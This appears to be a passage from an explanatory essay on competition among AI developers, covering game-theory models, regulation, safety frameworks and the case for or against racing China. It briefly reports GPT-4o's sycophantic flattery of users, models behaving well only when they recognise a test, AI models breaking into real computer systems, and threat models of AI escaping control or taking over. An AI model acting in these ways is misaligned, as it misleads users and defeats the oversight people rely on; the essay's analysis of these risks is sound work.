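Many of the people at risk also aren't customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of more than 8,000 cars that Volkswagen recalled in 2018 over a possible brake fault. Such a fault could endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in which car the owner bought. Some harms from AI would be even harder to bring to court. If people stop trusting what they read online, no single company is clearly to blame, and future generations can't sue over decisions that harm them.

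Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and a badly designed rule can increase the danger. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer the loosest rules. And if one developer suddenly got years ahead of the others, customers and courts would react too late to matter. When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, very few laws were aimed at AI. The European Union has since required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the dangers.

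Since these outside pressures may not be enough, Askell and colleagues ask what would make companies cooperate. Cooperating companies would still compete, but each would keep up an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that the others would too. The paper identifies five factors that make this more likely, illustrated here with the hospital case.

| Factor | What it means | How it might arise |
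|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | Outsiders confirm that B is still testing |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | Hospitals pay more for tested models |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses less if its rival is careless | Hospitals can change supplier later |
| Low advantage | A careless company gains less from a careful rival | Regulators fine early launches |
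| Shared downside | Both lose more when both are careless | A disaster would bring bans on both companies |

One practical change can affect several of these factors. Suppose hospitals could switch suppliers so easily that an early launch moved only $100 million of business instead of $200 million. In the assurance game, A would then need to be only 25% confident in B instead of 75%.

Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later. This can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like an assurance game. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-off games like the two above tend to be too pessimistic. But they warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game, since a company that expects to leave its rivals behind for good has little reason to fear retaliation. That warning matters more now that AI systems do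 a growing share of AI research.

Evidence that Askell and colleagues cite from two other industries suggests that self-regulation works better when a government regulator backs it up, though two schemes are a small sample. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies have a scheme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, can monitor it and impose real penalties.

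Antitrust law can also hinder voluntary cooperation. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that rivals who agree to pause development may be restricting output, which the law exists to prevent. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them from cooperating. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would allow. A government that wants companies to restrain themselves may therefore have to change antitrust rules first.

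Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to consider the worst case, but they don't believe it is true. They also worry that describing companies this way can make it true, since a developer that expects its rivals to be ruthless has less reason to hold back.

### Tegmark's charge against the companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. Six months later Tegmark said that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023).

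By March 2026 he was blaming the companies for the race itself, telling Axios, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He says they spent years stalling any broad and meaningful regulation. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks all of them gave in to the incentives, and finds Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

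The first payoff table supports part of this charge. A developer can say that it launches early because its rival would, but it can't give the same excuse for opposing a rule that would bind them both. In that table, an effective rule would spare each company its $150 million loss. The developer might object that the rule is badly drafted or fails to cover foreign rivals, and those can be good reasons. Or it might expect to win the race and prefer to run it, which would make its claim to be trapped hard to believe.

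The record is more mixed than Tegmark suggests, at least for Anthropic. Dario Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he had "always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company backed the bill, which the governor vetoed. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic and other safety advocates mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because nothing stronger seemed possible. That explanation is convenient for him but plausible, since few legislators took extreme risks seriously when chatbots could barely write code.

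It is also unclear whether pushing harder would have worked. Rivals had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and in November he argued for legislation on the grounds that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, count eleven weeks between the September call and their column, with no new laws and no real enforcement. That is a short time for a legislature, but the episode still shows that developers can't get a common rule whenever they want one. It is weak evidence of what they might have achieved in 2023, when the companies were smaller and the race was slower.

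### Rules that favour the leaders or come too late

Critics of this view worry that the rules would favour large developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small ones can't. The objection has some merit. If a safety programme cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about six and a half hours of revenue, but a start-up with $20 million in annual sales would have to close. A rule could exempt small developers, but, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

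Armstrong and colleagues' model complicates the objection. In it, fewer teams usually mean less danger, so a rule that kept some newcomers out could make the race safer even if it was unfair to them. The rule would also raise costs for customers and give the remaining companies more power, but the model includes neither effect. These drawbacks may be acceptable to people who mainly fear a disaster, but probably not to those who mainly fear a few very powerful companies.

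A better answer is that companies can be subject to rules without writing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and thinks regulation can change those incentives. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

Timing may be a bigger problem than capture. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, some people in AI safety had given up on legislation by November. They feared that by the following summer AI might be training more powerful successors without human help.

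Hashim and colleagues think it is too early to despair. Congress can move quickly when it wants to, and the states may be quicker. A report for California's governor proposed letting the state cap this kind of self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect promised to start work on the proposal with the legislature in January. Even if such a law passed early in 2027, it would take effect only months before the date the pessimists fear and would not bind developers in China.

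If legislation can't arrive in time, the remaining option is to persuade companies to slow down voluntarily, which the journalist Kelsey Piper calls "a terrible plan". Anyone who accepts the argument from competition has to agree, unless the companies are in an assurance game and can find a way to check on one another.

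## The view that competition can be made to reward safety

People who hold this third view agree that competition drives behaviour, and they want to change what it rewards. Voluntary restraint looks more promising if companies can profit from being careful. In the invented hospital case, developer A might then wait for purely selfish reasons.

### Safety as part of the product

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial case for this view at the White House on 29 September 2026: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Huang was sitting beside President Trump at the signing of a one-page accord in which six companies, including Nvidia, promised to police themselves. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*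 (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang also pressed Amodei about his warnings of AI's dangers at the same meeting. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it gains when the public trusts AI and when developers keep building, which is a reason to check Huang's claim but doesn't make it false.

On this view, a company that sells subscriptions earns most of its money from customers who stay, and customers leave products that let them down. Testing for faults is therefore ordinary quality control, which a company will pay for even without an ethical commitment.

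OpenAI had a case like this in April 2025. On Friday the 25th it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. A regulator would have struggled to move that fast. OpenAI gives this timetable in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it also promises to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

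The same account also shows a weakness in the argument, because customers' preferences helped to create the problem that their feedback later helped to expose. One likely cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who had tried it liked it.

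It's also doubtful that the repair fully solved the problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested ChatGPT shortly after the rollback and wrote on Substack that the results were "extremely weird". Another post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, blames GPT-4o for delusions and suicides that continued after the rollback. The post was, by its own account, "banged out" in an afternoon, and it is not good evidence that GPT-4o caused these harms. But it is reasonable to worry that the problem persisted, because people who enjoy a flattering chatbot have no reason to complain about it.

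Customers put most pressure on a company over faults they see often. Suppose a fault in A's hospital model has a 90% chance of annoying hospitals so much that they cancel $300 million of contracts. The expected loss is $270 million, which is more than the $200 million A gains by launching early, so A waits. But the original fault had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so in 99 launches out of 100 the hospitals would see a good product that arrived a month early, and they would reward A for it. Häggström and the other pessimists most fear rare disasters, and customers have almost no experience of these to judge by.

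Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further, arguing that competition to release models also funds tools that find subtler faults. One such tool, Petri, puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and a second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave researchers their first measure of alignment that they could steadily improve. During 2025 the scores got better at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

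That is real progress on faults an ordinary customer might never notice. But any measure becomes less reliable once developers work to improve their score on it, and models that recognise a test can behave well only while they are being tested. Rinehart, writing in April 2026, grants that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. A few months later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems.

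### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies less on customers. In the race to the top as he describes it, Anthropic is supposed to prove by its own conduct that a company can work responsibly, and "market-like forces" are then supposed to push its rivals to do the same. He denies that the race means rushing to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

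Publication is the simplest of these channels. Safety research is expensive, but when Anthropic publishes a method, its rivals can use it for much less than it cost to develop. They don't have to care about safety to do this, as long as the method solves a problem they have too. Publication works less well for safeguards that make a model slower or less useful, because rivals that adopt them still face those drawbacks.

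Losing job candidates over a responsible practice can make a company more interested in it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some such practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have said this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

A rival's decision to adopt X should then depend on what X costs. Suppose that losing a top researcher costs a company $10 million and that X costs $20 million. Adopting X is worthwhile if the company would otherwise lose three researchers. But if X means delaying a launch by a month, at a cost of $200 million, the company would have to expect to lose more than twenty. Recruits can therefore probably get rivals to adopt cheap practices, but they are unlikely to get them to accept long delays unless very many refuse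 to join.

Amodei doesn't say what X was or which companies changed, so outsiders can't check how often this has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it "a cool dynamic" but suspects that some candidates praise X to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about X. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, though a company that adopts a practice because of a misunderstanding may drop it after finding out.

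Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic sometimes occurs with customers and the media. For example, a hospital might ask every supplier for a safety report after seeing one from Anthropic, or a journalist might ask a rival why it doesn't publish one.

The last channel is public oversight. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its own risks, legislators and outside researchers can ask the whole industry better questions. This could change a rival's behaviour even if the rival loses no customers or recruits.

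A safety practice helps Anthropic attract recruits away from rivals only until the rivals copy it. Anthropic then needs a better practice to regain the advantage, which in principle could keep raising standards for years. This also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to look safer than its rivals, which is easier than being safe.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote to the essay says that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. He thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy despite many mistakes, but he is not a neutral judge. Following one practice from company to company is more useful than relying on his assessment.

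### How the safety framework spread

Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example of the race to the top. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023.

| Date | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
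| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 12 |

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, counted these twelve in March 2025. Nine months later, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve, so the policies had stopped spreading, at least for the time being.

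Imitation explains fairly well how safety frameworks began to spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within eight months, when no law required a framework, and they used the same basic design, in which a company tests for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. But the design wasn't solely Anthropic's, since METR introduced the idea in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) reports that the British government also asked developers to describe such policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. That request gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a reason to adopt frameworks besides matching a rival.

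Shared political pressure explains more of what came next. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later, and most of the last seven frameworks appeared around the time of the Paris summit. All twelve companies with a framework had made the promise, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made it and did not publish a framework.

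This doesn't prove that the promise caused the publications, since the companies most willing to publish were probably also the most willing to sign. But Meta published 17 months after Anthropic, in the month of the deadline, which suggests the promise played a part. If lost recruits had been the main reason, Meta would have had no particular reason to publish that month.

Regulation came too late to explain the first twelve directly. The European Union issued its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Some companies may have expected these rules, because the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024. Law seems to matter more now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines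 approached.

Even so, Anthropic's example may have mattered a good deal. Governments needed something specific to ask for in Seoul, and they could point to the written policies that three companies already had. Anthropic probably influenced Meta indirectly, through governments. This supports Amodei's claim to have changed the industry more than it supports his claim that market-like forces caused the change.

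The companies also copied the practice of publishing a framework more readily than they copied the commitments in it. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine include conditions for stopping a release and eight include conditions for halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

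They then calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best answer that any of the twelve had given on each criterion. Anthropic has an officer whose duties include approving the training and release of models, but eight of the companies mention no such role. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group that none of the others comes close to matching. G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. A strong race to the top should lead companies to adopt these ideas from one another, but most companies haven't.

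Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly. Their standard is also deliberately high for such a young industry. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. These caveats don't affect the gap between what the companies promise and what their rivals have shown to be possible.

### Safer is not the same as safe enough

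In an April 2025 post, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler accepts that competition makes companies fix some faults, including one in GPT-4o. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He gives Meta's 17-month delay as his main example and says that the race, if there is one, isn't very fast.

The success of a race to the top depends heavily on the company slowest to join it. In the earlier example, three developers each had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the race cuts the risk from two of them to 1% each, while the third ignores it. The total falls by half, from 12% to 6%, but two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the third company.

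Deliberate misuse is a harder problem, because a criminal can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that we are only as safe as the least safe model. This is about right for misuse but too pessimistic about accidents, since each careful developer at least removes its own share of the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that the companies furthest behind on safety aren't catching up. In July 2026 its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies (out of nine) that had also been graded the previous winter, only Meta had improved, three had stayed level and four had fallen. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and had added two new measures of harm, so small changes in grade may not mean much. But if Anthropic's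 example were leading the others to improve, more companies than Meta should have raised their grades.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that promised a framework in Seoul but had not published one, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

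The best reply to Adler is that voluntary practices can become law. A legislature can more easily require something that several companies already do, because the others can't call it impossible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU's code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use safety frameworks much like those that companies first wrote voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework.

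The idea has reached China too, in a weaker form. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework that companies could adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory.

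Much of Adler's point still holds if this reply is right, since it ultimately takes a law to make the reluctant companies follow. He would probably be content with that, because in the subtitle of his post he asks for minimum safety practices that "lift up the floor", and he credits Anthropic with never having claimed that a race to the top was enough. Amodei also supports legislation, so the two differ mainly in how much they expect from competition before a law passes.

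The American laws also require fairly little. SB 53 mostly lets developers decide what their frameworks promise, and the fine for each violation is at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise than a vague one, so the law gives companies a small reason to be vague. For frameworks to keep improving, competition for recruits would have to outweigh that reason.

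### Is the top high enough?

Mowshowitz objects instead that even Anthropic's standard, the "top" in the race to the top, is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, every rival could match Anthropic and the world would still be in serious danger. Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems sooner, and Mowshowitz thinks the benefits of competing on safety don't justify this acceleration.

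The available grades support his view. The Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and its reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, the highest of their twelve scores.

A defender of Anthropic can answer that a low standard is a starting point. Before 2023 there were no frameworks to assess, and now outsiders can identify exactly what each one lacks. Anthropic's voluntary policy also went further than it had to. Stelling and colleagues found it more comprehensive than the separate document the company published in December 2025 to comply with new laws. And if Anthropic makes a rival slightly safer, that is still a gain, even if the rival should have become much safer.

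That answer is convincing only if standards keep rising, and they have recently fallen on the most expensive commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to rival models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Companies can copy each other's weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, and the weaker ones save them money.

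Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes in a footnote. In the earlier example of a careful developer joining three rivals, the total risk was 11% or 13%, depending on how much its arrival sped up the field. Suppose those figures describe Anthropic in the lead. If being in second place makes its rivals 15% safer instead of 25%, but raises the risks by only a twentieth, the total is 11.8%. That is safer than leading if Anthropic's lead would speed up the field enough to bring the risk to 13%, but riskier if leading would bring it to only 11%.

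These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Amodei's best argument for leading is that rivals pay more attention to a company that is beating them. A company in second place would have to stay close enough to the front to attract the best researchers, and holding back by the right amount may be very hard when its rivals release new models every few months.

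## The view that winning the race is itself a moral duty

In the hospital example, the patients had no reason to care which company launched first. People who hold the fourth view think it matters enormously who builds the most powerful AI first, and conclude that a conscientious country or company has a duty to win.

In June 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that if China won the race, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A few days later, Amodei (2026) agreed with him in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Yet in his essay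 Amodei mainly asked the industry to slow down, so people can fear a Chinese lead without favouring maximum speed.

An American official may want to win the race simply because it would be good for Americans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes this motive from the moral view, which also requires that winning be much better for the world.

### Three reasons for wanting to win

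One reason given for a duty to win the race is to keep authoritarian states from leading. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. Those people cost money and sometimes refuse orders, and AI could replace them. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control people on a scale that human staff alone could not manage.

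In his June essay Amodei adds a military argument. He imagines AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. A nation without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In November he concluded that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

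Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that AI companies have "a responsibility to put America's national security first". Anthropic refuses to serve businesses with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. This policy costs it revenue, which is some evidence of sincerity, though it also keeps a useful tool from competitors.

This is the replaceability argument with a dictatorship as the replacement. It assumes that the winning democracy will stay democratic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Amodei shares this worry. In his June essay, he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies. The argument therefore supports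 the claim that a country with working limits on its own government should lead, which is narrower than the claim that America must win.

Another reason is that AI-driven medicine could save lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits".

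About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI-driven medicine could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would lead to 20 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk also amounts to 20 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it cut the risk by more than a quarter of a point. Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe far higher than that and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, so on these invented figures his own beliefs favour delay.

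Delaying AI by a year may also delay cures by less than a year. Amodei says a typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and faster approval could save some of that time without faster AI. In any case, the prospect of cures is a reason to develop AI quickly, not to win the race, because a cure developed in Shanghai would save as many lives as one developed in San Francisco.

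The last reason is that a careful leader can use its lead to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader also takes more care the further ahead it is. Anthropic adds that a close race makes companies rush their releases and makes governments afraid to regulate. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

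Bauschard reports that Amodei, in his September essay, says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed. After a year, they have made six months' progress and their Chinese rivals have made twelve, so the lead is gone and safety researchers have gained six months. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would require a lead of that length, and Anthropic estimated in May that the lead was at least several months. Any part of the lead used for safety is also no longer available for military superiority.

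### Does a lead last, and does it bring power?

The geopolitical argument and the argument about spending a lead both depend on the lead lasting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. Advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, partly because a follower can train its model on the leading model's answers, a method called distillation. A state can also steal the model. Their paper places AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only level five can stop a determined state.

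Anthropic's own account supports this doubt, since it attributes Chinese developers' ability to stay close to distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy most of it overnight. A country that wants to win should therefore care a great deal about security, and hurrying leaves less time for it.

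A lasting lead also has to bring power. The strongest claim is that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this might take an enormous gap. If each generation of AI is one level, level 30 might be able to dominate level 15 but not level 29. Amodei's comparison with Marines and swordsmen has a similar difficulty, because it depends on a three-year gap and Anthropic hopes for two years at most. But if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a few months could matter as much as several years do now.

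Bauschard adds that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. Someone has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. He thinks a general lead matters less than a capability the other side can't counter. A short lead probably matters most in hacking, since software needs no factory. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed those flaws.

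The leader must also stay in control of its AI. Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey the state that built it. That is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes does mention the risk that Chinese developers will lose control. But it also describes American companies as "carefully preventing" that risk, which is generous given the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer.

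Supporters of racing sometimes reply that an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, would turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also raise the chance that nobody could control the resulting AI, in which case the advantage would belong to the AI and be no use to the country that won.

### Why racing may not pay even for the winner

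*Against racing to AGI* begins by conceding much to supporters of racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. A country races if it shapes its AI policy mainly to reach AGI first. On the supporters' assumptions, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise one country's payoffs in three steps, using the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

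| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision rests on three arguments about the downsides. One is that a race could end in catastrophe, which the paper defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, in several ways. AI with the wrong goals could take over. People could misuse obedient AI or start a war to stop a rival. Rapid change could break down one institution after another, and people could gradually hand power to machines in order to stay competitive. If each of these five dangers had a 4% chance, a number invented for illustration, the chance of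 at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Even a perfect method of making AI do what its makers intend would remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals, leaving about 15%.

Society also needs time to pass laws and negotiate treaties. No advance in machine learning will make legislators and diplomats much faster, and a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

The remaining argument concerns safety research. Much of it consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping if it is. Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If it doubles the pace of development, they get six months with a model instead of twelve before a more powerful one replaces it.

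Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Amodei makes a version of this point about 2023, when he thinks a pause would have made little sense. He writes that working on the safety of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants more time to study them. The reply is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023.

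The second row of the table shows that more danger doesn't by itself make restraint the better choice. A country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. In the third row, doubts about a decisive advantage cut the reward for racing while the rival holds back to 3, the same as for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the better choice in every case. That is strictly true, but it does little to favor restraint, because racing is still better unless the rival is certain to hold back.

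So the last row matters most. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 5p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when p exceeds one third. If cooperation were worth 4 instead of 5, p would have to exceed one half. The paper's case against racing depends on cooperation being valuable and on each country having reasonable grounds to expect it.

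The paper offers two ways to provide those grounds. Countries could agree on safety rules, check that everyone keeps them and punish those that don't, for instance with economic sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union reached some such agreements while they were enemies. The other option is deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend cooperation and are undecided about deterrence. If data centres became too secure to hack, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Better algorithms would also eventually let a country train dangerous AI without a large data centre to attack.

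### What the losing side might do

Rendall and colleagues add two other dangers to that of war. The "triple risk" in their title is that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI altogether. States have faced the first two in earlier arms races, but the third is new.

Governments can count each other's missiles by satellite, but they have no comparable way to measure each other's AI capabilities, so two rivals may both believe they would win a war. Each may also fear that the other's AI will soon find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, which would give that government a reason to strike while its weapons still work. Most of this would apply to a slower competition too, but a race leaves less time to negotiate and puts more pressure on governments to let machines make quick decisions. Taiwan adds to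 the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own.

Such a war may also be unlikely, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues note that this disbelief makes a preventive war less likely but also makes leaders careless about losing control. If a rival's AI visibly began to improve itself, leaders might change their minds within weeks.

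The more certain it is that the winner could dominate the world, the more reason the losing side has to attack before the winner finishes, which is a problem for anyone who thinks there is a duty to win. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking such an attack, and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They also think he assumed too readily that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety.

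A sense of duty may also make people accept too much risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". People who call winning a duty rarely estimate how much a race would reduce the chance of a lasting world dictatorship or increase the chance of extinction. For someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, a race that cut the chance of dictatorship by ten percentage points would be justified only if it added less than five points to the chance of extinction.

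### Is China running the same race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it knew its rival would race no matter what. They think nobody can know this, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. In the last row of their table, racing becomes China's better choice only if China thinks the chance of America holding back is less than one third. A few years of American speeches about winning at any cost could lead China to believe that.

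Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race carries its own dangers, besides the risk that a real race would lead developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for signs that China was racing to AGI. He found none in its public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also thinks the story creates mistrust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

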